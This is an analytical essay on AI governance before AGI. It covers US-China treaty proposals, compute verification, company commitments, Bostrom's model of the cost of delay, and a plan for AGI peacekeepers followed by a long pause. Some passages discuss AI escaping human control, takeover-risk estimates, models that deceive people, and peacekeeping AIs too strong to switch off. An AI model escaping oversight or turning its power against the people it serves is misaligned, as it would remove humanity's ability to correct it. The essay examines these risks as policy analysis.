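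## Limited safety agreements before AGI

The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, trade and much else. Supporters of reaching an agreement before AGI think the two governments could still limit AI together, because both would suffer if an AI system escaped human control, whoever had built it. The Cold War treaties on Antarctica and outer space are encouraging precedents, although the superpowers had much less to gain there than the United States and China expect to gain from AGI.

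Such a deal does not require trust, but each side must have a good chance of catching the other if it cheats. The payoffs in the case for racing give an idea of how good. A state gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it alone races, and 2 if both do. Suppose a state signs a deal and then races in secret, and its rival finds out in time with probability p and starts racing too. Keeping the deal is better than cheating if

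4(1 − p) + 2p < 3,

so p must be more than one half. But if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, winning in secret might be worth 10 instead of 4, and p would have to be more than seven eighths. People who expect AGI to be decisive therefore need better inspections before they can accept a treaty, which helps to explain why Aschenbrenner considers an early one fanciful.

### MIRI's draft: a halt to large training runs

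MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the strictest of the detailed proposals. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council and would then bring in as many other countries as they could. The draft is meant to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so it would hold back AGI as well as superintelligence.

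Its main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without permission.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialized AI such as self-driving cars.

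Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the draft also bans research that would advance general AI or make the treaty harder to verify. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If that failed, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force.

MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Governments could add other conditions, such as reducing the geopolitical instability that AI might cause, which would make a limited agreement a way of establishing order before AGI.

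MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once. It illustrates a staged approach that starts with transparency and other steps to build confidence, then adds restrictions as political support grows.

### *AI 2040*: ten more years and open research

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 without stopping AI development. The United States and China would make a verified deal to restrain algorithmic progress while computing power grew, and to keep several developers near the frontier. The AI Futures Project recommends this scenario rather than predicting it, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

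The deal also requires AI researchers to make their ideas public, whereas MIRI would make much of the same research illegal. If everyone can read about a discovery, no company gains much of a lead from it. Gan's race model partly supports this, since its companies slow down when they all publish their discoveries at once. Openness also helps outsiders judge whether a company's safety claims are true.

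In the online discussion of the scenario, a critic objected that if researchers keep publishing, somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would allow only people with security clearances to share advanced ideas, and would have the US and China station officials in each other's labs. One of the scenario's creators answered that restricting what researchers can say would probably make the public worse at assessing the risks. Another reader pointed out that both governments would still know about any such algorithm, and each could use it secretly. The critic's rules would keep a dangerous discovery from most of the world, but the two governments would still have to trust each other not to use it.

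How much this matters depends on whether a small lab could make such a discovery. One reader estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms requires a lot of computing power, in which case controlling the large data centers would limit most of that progress. Another participant would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. That approach would also avoid the stockpile of computing power that makes the collapse of Plan A so dangerous.

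### Amodei's plan: evaluators inside companies first

Dario Amodei asks for much less. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
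2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models then, unlike today's, could not act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to study those problems.

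In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two waits of 90 days would use up most of a seven-month lead over China, so the rule would be easier to keep if Chinese companies followed it too.

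| | MIRI's draft | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The United States and China | The United States and China | Companies, then democracies |
| Length of delay | Potentially decades | About ten years | A year or two would already help |
| Computing power | Strict limits on training | Keeps growing | No general limit, but export controls on China stay |
| AI research | Illegal if it advances general AI | Public | Continues inside companies |
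| America's lead | Given up | Harder to keep, since rivals can read the research | Kept |

The last row may matter most to the two governments. MIRI concedes that its draft would give up America's technological lead. Chinese companies have already trained models above the draft's limit, so the two countries would be level in new training. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep advanced chips from China. Beijing therefore has more reason to accept MIRI's terms than Amodei's, while the reverse is true for Washington.

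### Counting chips and checking how people use them

Verification is possible at all because frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. Under MIRI's draft, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Find the existing chips.** Governments compare sales records, company reports, electricity use, satellite and other intelligence, and tips from whistleblowers. They can also demand inspections of suspicious sites.
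2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors follow them from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them to a secret data center.
3. **Bring the chips together.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
4. **Check their use.** Inspectors with physical access find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.
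5. **Watch the researchers.** Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

A voluntary register of chips would be easier to negotiate. But MIRI expects that each government would assume the other was hiding chips, and the suspicion alone could end the agreement.

The 16-chip limit makes cheating slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. To get there faster, a cheater would need either many hidden clusters working together or one much larger site, which would use more electricity and be easier to find.

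Inspections also create a risk of spying. A Chinese inspector who can tell what an American company is training may also learn the company's training methods. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan.

Embedded evaluators can see things that a chip inspector can't, such as whether a company ignored a failed safety test, but they are less useful for a treaty. An American evaluator may reassure the American public, but the Chinese government would want to choose its own evaluators, and no American company has offered that. Even in the United States, evaluators have had less access than promised. According to thezvi, AI companies have let evaluators in but have not treated them fully like employees, in order to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts that anyone can write rules for risk reports that an unwilling company could not get around.

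### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Past trends suggest that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Fixed limits would therefore soon become too loose to work. After three years, the 16 unmonitored chips could complete in about eight weeks a training run that would originally have taken four years. After a little more than four years, a model that originally needed 10²⁴ operations would need fewer than 10²², and anyone could train it without permission.

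Governments could lower the limits each year to keep up, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI thinks would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments might get no warning of the next such idea.

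MIRI's answer is the ban on research, which is the hardest part of its proposal to check. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without the power lines and cooling that can give away a secret data center. Inspectors could require medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods and treat any unfamiliar method as a sign of illegal research, but that would catch only people who used their discoveries in a monitored facility.

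A treaty also gets harder to design if governments wait. MIRI argues that they should halt AI development before systems are dangerous or can do much of AI research, because after either point governments would have to control the running of models as well as the training. Models already write most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed in 2027 might well need these more intrusive controls from the start.

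Because MIRI's draft treaty lets countries keep their chips, a government could openly break it by withdrawing, expelling the inspectors and beginning training at once. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others time to respond. But people would then lose the AI they already use. MIRI chose to let countries keep their chips, so its draft relies on governments being willing to enforce the treaty quickly.

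### What AI companies have promised

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). They were asking for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown itself. IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials use their dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together.

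Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which endorses the argument but no particular policy. Anthropic later decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, a greater sacrifice and so a stronger sign that it means what it says. But that decision did not oblige competitors to wait.

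On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves open whether Congress should eventually make these steps law.

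The promises became more specific on December 3, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim for a first board review by then. These steps could prepare companies for a stricter agreement later, since an auditor who already knows a company's systems could also check compliance with a speed limit. The accord sets no such limit and doesn't cover China's developers.

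### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports.

The most definite results so far came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council published almost the same text, except that it kept the term "AI". Both governments have therefore publicly committed to the same two measures, and both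 said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, got into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing might have only hours to decide whether this was an act of war, and a call from Washington could persuade it to wait. But the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

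Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. It also reports that Xi said the countries should communicate more about AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, which is his position rather than a commitment by both sides. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the action plan.

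### What officials have only said

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an apparently larger agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action and not to let AI launch one by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it, and Xinhua's account does not mention military AI.

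The promise is also vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since a satellite can't show whether an officer thought about a target or just accepted the computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the computer's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

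Also on November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super". This was a notable change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of the guardrails, gave a date for negotiating them or explained how they would apply to the two countries.

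Even the progress of the September dialogue is uncertain. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on November 11 that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. This is evidence that officials are talking, but not that they have agreed on any limit or inspection.

### Why both governments object to slowing down

Trump's main objection is that slowing down means losing. WBOI's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. When he announced the companies' accord, he said the race would have a winner and probably no second place. If he believes this, he must also think a country could gain a great deal by cheating on a treaty, so only very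 reliable inspections would satisfy him. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. That is compatible with the joint guardrails only if they are a narrow arrangement between two governments.

Beijing objects that the proposed slowdown is unfair. According to WBOI, a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused its supporters of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI.

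This objection has some force. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation. Under his plan, the United States would invite China to cooperate on safety while continuing to limit how fast China could advance. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington likewise aims to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. From the American side, the restrictions help make a slowdown safe, because China could not easily use it to get ahead.

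Neither Beijing nor Washington denies the danger. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and Trump says "we have to watch it". The two governments seem to disagree with advocates of slowing down mainly about the size of the risk and who would bear the burden of reducing it. A deal might therefore have to include something for China, such as access to chips inside monitored data centers. MIRI proposes offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join, and Washington could make Beijing the same offer if it were willing to relax its controls.

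### Countries outside the deal

A deal between two countries would work only until a third caught up. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the frontier. A joint pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else did. Two years or so could be enough for Amodei's purposes but not for MIRI's.

MIRI expects that the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join the agreement. It also wants only a few countries to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Countries with no vote might reasonably see this as two powers keeping AGI for themselves.

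The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism of Amodei's earlier proposals for democratic cooperation. It argues that risks of this size require institutions with legitimacy beyond one group of countries. Under its proposal, the UN General Assembly would start talks on verification, the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards, and a body with wider membership could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer but slower to create. One compromise would be for Washington and Beijing to limit their own developers first, since those limits affect other countries least, and to give other countries a vote before imposing limits on them.

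### Critics who want a ban, and critics who suspect the companies

Some people think a slowdown is far too little. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage, wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a vastly more capable superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

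The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If researchers need only another year or two, Amodei's plan would provide most of the benefit of a ban with much smaller drawbacks. If they need decades, it would only postpone a disaster. A modest agreement could still help bring about a ban, because both need inspectors, chip records and ways to report violations. But it could also delay a ban until it is harder to enforce. Data centers keep multiplying, and MIRI warns that governments may start building secret ones as they come to see AI as a source of power.

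Other critics think the companies want to protect themselves. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Strict rules can also favor large companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors. And export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals directly.

Some parts of Amodei's proposal do not fit this explanation well. He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both would expose Anthropic to more costs. A company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, so it is better to ask whether each part of the proposal reduces the danger. By that standard, outside evaluators are easier to defend than a rule that would make it expensive to start a small AI company.

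### Do small agreements build a wider order or depend on one?

The September agreements show that governments can take small steps without settling their disputes. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Shenzhen even though a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect that day. Military contacts have grown too. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defense officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3 and on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air later that month.

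Small agreements may make larger ones easier by producing evidence and experience. If China promptly reports an AI accident, the United States learns that the channel works and that China was willing to use it honestly in that case. Inspectors who have counted the chips in one data center will be better at counting them in a hundred. This is the idea behind MIRI's stages, and arms control has often developed this way.

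But the steps so far have required little of either government, and progress on a more demanding one has been slow. After the September visit, Beijing revealed that the two militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that disagreements among American officials have slowed the work. Signing such a memorandum would be a much smaller concession than opening data centers to a rival's inspectors. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks China's aim at the summits was simply to keep talking. If so, the meetings could continue for years without leading to any limits on AI.

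Xi also warned Trump in Shenzhen to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and a crisis over the island could close the incident channel when both sides needed it most. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to keep the channel open during other disputes. That agreement would itself be a modest part of a stable order. On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and did not seek regime change. Such assurances might help preserve an AI agreement, although Colby also insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region.

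MIRI thinks governments will accept strict limits once their leaders understand the risk of extinction, even if they remain divided on other issues. The race model of Roussel and colleagues supports this possibility, because states in it that fear a disaster enough will pause even if their relations don't improve. On this view, a demanding agreement depends more on shared fear than on a general peace. If leaders don't share that fear, better relations could still make a deal less risky, because each side would have less to lose if the other cheated. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start writing down the joint guardrails.

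## Building AGI first and settling the order afterwards

One argument for building AGI first is that even a modest agreement delays it, and people die in the meantime of diseases that AGI might have cured. Another is that AGI might be better than diplomats at making and enforcing a settlement.

### The cost of waiting

In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the most detailed case for taking the harm of delay seriously. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and even aging. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, because nobody is safe now.

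His paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general rule is to accept any risk below 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

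This rule compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want to delay AGI would build it eventually, so the paper's model of timing matters more. In that model, each year safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage and one person in 40 dies of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch.

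Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait cuts it by about 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but a launch would have killed half of them anyway, so the cost is only 1.25 points. Waiting stays worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. Bostrom gives the best waiting time for many such combinations:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
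|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. They are short when it is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

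The results also depend on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years when people value each successive year 3% less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero.

### What the model implies about waiting for a world order

The same formula applies to waiting for a stable world order. Suppose waiting 20 years would make superintelligence perfectly safe. In the model, 39% of the people alive today would die during that time, so waiting would raise their life expectancy only if the risk of launching now were above about 38%.

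That threshold is too high, because the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people die when they are old, and much of the world's population is young. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year wait, and the threshold would fall to about 14%.

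Many people who favor waiting think the risk is higher than that. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 75% with almost no safety effort and 7% after ten years of cooperation and safety work. If a takeover killed everyone, launching now would give people alive today an average of 350 more years of life, while launching after those ten years would give them about 1,020, even with the model's exaggerated death rate. Concern for people alive today can therefore support a long wait if it makes AI much safer.

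### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Another model distinguishes the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Safety researchers today have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will differ. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects safety research to advance quickly at that point, then slow down once researchers have solved the easier problems.

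In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a 50% risk and 2.2 years for an 80% risk. In the 50% case, the risk would be about 39% when AGI arrived, 27% three and a half months later, and 20% at launch.

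If the people in charge could also speed up the development of AGI, the best plan in the model would often be to do so. In the 50% case, that plan is to build AGI immediately if they can, then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier than in the best plan without speeding up, at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth": hurry to build AGI, then take time before deploying it.

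Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the length of the pause in advance. Suppose nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but researchers test it repeatedly, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the five-year scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, good results allow an earlier launch. As Bostrom points out, tests help only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

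The motto is hard to follow in a race. A seven-month lead is too short for a pause of nine months, let alone 1.3 years. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that today's leads are short. He thinks the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time if their projects were level, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle. They would have to prepare those inspections before AGI arrived, so even a plan to build first may need a limited agreement.

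World politics also affects the best length of the pause. If AGI were available today with an 80% risk, the best pause in the model would be 6.3 years. That would fall to 2.6 years if the world became dangerous enough to double the death rate during the pause. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, concern for existing people would favor much slower AI development. A lasting peace would provide part of that safety, so people would have less reason to hurry if they already had one.

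### Objections to counting only existing people

Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves them out, and says that, all things considered, he would not endorse a purely person-affecting view (one that counts only existing people). One reader rebuilt the model to account for future generations, supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Over that time the risk would fall to about 6%, and existing people could still expect about 1,000 more years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which considers humanity as a whole, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble, far below the roughly 20% at which Bostrom's models often recommend launching.

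Bostrom also says that his probability of doom could stand for the share of people who die. Another reader objected that, under the simple rule, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain to give everyone else 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The reader considers a 97% chance of killing everyone even worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the rule is only a test of whether life expectancy rises, and that passing it does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. This is a fair defense of the simple rule, but under his more cautious models it can still be acceptable to take large risks with everyone's lives on behalf of people who have not agreed to them.

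A central objection in *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also expects that most people would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people would accept the trade. If Haggstrom is right about consent, some worldwide political process has to come before superintelligence, though it could be much narrower than a settlement of the great powers' disputes.

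The model also assumes that everyone shares in the benefits. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average life expectancy would rise by a few hours, which would justify almost no risk. Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's estimate of the benefits therefore depends on a political settlement that his model assumes. As Forethought argues, people are most likely to agree to share power before they know who will win.

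### Bostrom's own warning about pauses

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could be worse than no pause. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce it, and the world could become more totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, making progress explosive once the pause ends. A pause that everyone expected to be short could also become permanent. He thinks a strict international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

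Haggstrom is not satisfied by the disclaimer. He accuses Bostrom of leaving room to disown his conclusions while encouraging people to act on them, and fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. The abstract invites such a reading, since it says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" without repeating how much this conclusion depends on leaving out future generations.

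### Using AGI to keep the peace, then stopping

The other argument for building first is that AGI could create the order that diplomats have failed to create. One proposal, written in response to *AI 2040: Plan A*, is to use AI just capable enough to keep the peace, then pause development for a long time before superintelligence. Its author would prefer an earlier pause, but wants a fallback in case AI gives one country or coalition the ability to overpower all the others, at which point nobody would need to keep racing.

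The plan has four steps:

1. A coalition, or the winner of a war, uses AI roughly as capable as very talented people, running in huge numbers, to gain military control.
2. Other countries can keep their sovereignty if they give up their most dangerous weapons and accept monitoring. Nuclear powers might get extra resources in return.
3. The AI systems stop anyone from building superintelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and stop the major powers from invading each other.
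4. Development halts, perhaps for a century, while people decide what they want to do next.

The main difference from *AI 2040* is that the fallback plan would leave superintelligence to later generations. The AI Futures Project's scenario continues to superintelligence in the 2040s. According to Axios, the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

The first step is the most dangerous. If every nuclear power joins willingly, the AI may need only to monitor them. If one refuses, the coalition has to disable that country's arsenal, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the missiles' wires. A government that expected such an attack might launch its missiles first. The plan is therefore much safer if the powers reach a broad agreement, which they would have to negotiate before the AI was strong enough to impose one.

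### How much alignment peacekeeping needs

The peacekeeping AIs must be stronger than any country's human forces, or a government could leave the deal by switching off the systems on its territory. But people may then be unable to stop the AIs if they turn out to be misaligned. The AIs would need to resist bribery, hacking and clever arguments for years, and never use their power for anything outside their instructions.

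The plan's author thinks this is difficult but much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Keeping the peace is a fairly narrow task. The author would trust some people to do it even if there were a billion copies of them, so AIs with similar abilities and characters might also be trustworthy. A superintelligence, by contrast, could come to think in concepts that humans cannot follow, and might be so persuasive that nobody could tell its advice from manipulation.

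Critics in the online discussion asked whether this difference matters. They argued that AIs trustworthy enough to control the world's weapons should also be trustworthy enough to build their successors, or wise enough to refuse. If the AIs are not trustworthy, they said, humanity is already lost when it hands over its armies, and a pause comes too late. The author replied that a large group of AIs about as thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher at an AI company might keep the peace well, with suitable checks and balances. However, the author would not trust the same group to choose the values of a superintelligence.

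The two jobs are indeed different. A soldier can guard a treaty without being able to write a better one. But even a narrow job can go wrong if it lasts long enough. To use invented numbers, if each new generation of AI has a 95% chance of aligning the next one correctly, ten generations have about a 60% chance of success. If a peacekeeping force has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting a century. The long pause is safer only if its yearly risk is very low or if people use the time to make the next step safer.

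One critic doubted that studying weaker systems would solve problems such as a superintelligence's incomprehensible concepts, which might be just as hard after a century of such work. The critic had no technical solution and suggested gradual change instead. People could raise one or two generations in a richer and more peaceful world. Those generations, perhaps with genetic enhancement later, could then decide how to continue. By comparison, five or ten years is about two election cycles, which gives ordinary voters little time to understand and approve such a change.

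### Who would control the peacekeepers

If one country wins a war and builds the system, the others depend on its goodwill. The plan's author hopes the winner would be generous, as the United States was to Japan after the Second World War. But nobody could make the winner stay generous, so this version violates the plurality condition.

A coalition could give several governments joint control of the AIs. The AIs might then protect each country from the others, but no country could protect itself if the AIs, or the governments commanding them, turned against it. If every major power had to agree to change the AIs' instructions, any one of them could keep an outdated arrangement in place forever, but if a majority were enough, it could turn the AIs against the rest.

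Monitoring creates a further danger of tyranny, because a system that can find every secret weapons laboratory can probably find every secret political meeting too. Technology might let the AIs report only treaty violations, but citizens would need a way to check that nobody had secretly widened the search.

The pause might also never end, and Bostrom describes how this could happen even if nobody wanted it to. The people in charge may usually be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a little longer, and when the chosen date arrives, a new group in the same position may postpone it again. He worries most about this when one dominant actor or international body controls the timing. The plan suggests preventing this by setting dates in advance. Development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship to colonize another star system might leave after 200, unless 80% of people voted against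 it. This would make stagnation less likely, but it could also force through a dangerous step that 79% of people opposed.

A century's pause also conflicts with the argument that waiting is harmful, since nearly everyone alive today would die before the pause ended. The two could be compatible if the peacekeeping AIs, or similar ones, could cure aging without becoming superintelligent. In Bostrom's model, if AGI were available today with a 50% risk, removing most deaths from aging during the pause would lengthen the best wait from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With less discounting of the future, the best wait would be about 15 years. That is still much less than a century, so a longer pause would have to be justified by concern for later generations.

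### AI as a negotiator or inspector

AI might help governments reach a settlement even if it doesn't command an army. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to predict the consequences of major decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war, and Kreps has similar hopes for AGI. These predictions are reasonable, but there is little direct evidence that AI can settle disputes between hostile governments.

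Better advice would help most when governments have missed a deal that both would accept, and less when they understand the deal but don't trust each other to keep it. For example, a cleverer mediator might not have rescued the Baruch Plan, since neither side wanted to give up its advantage first. Each government might also suspect that the other had trained an AI mediator to favor its own side.

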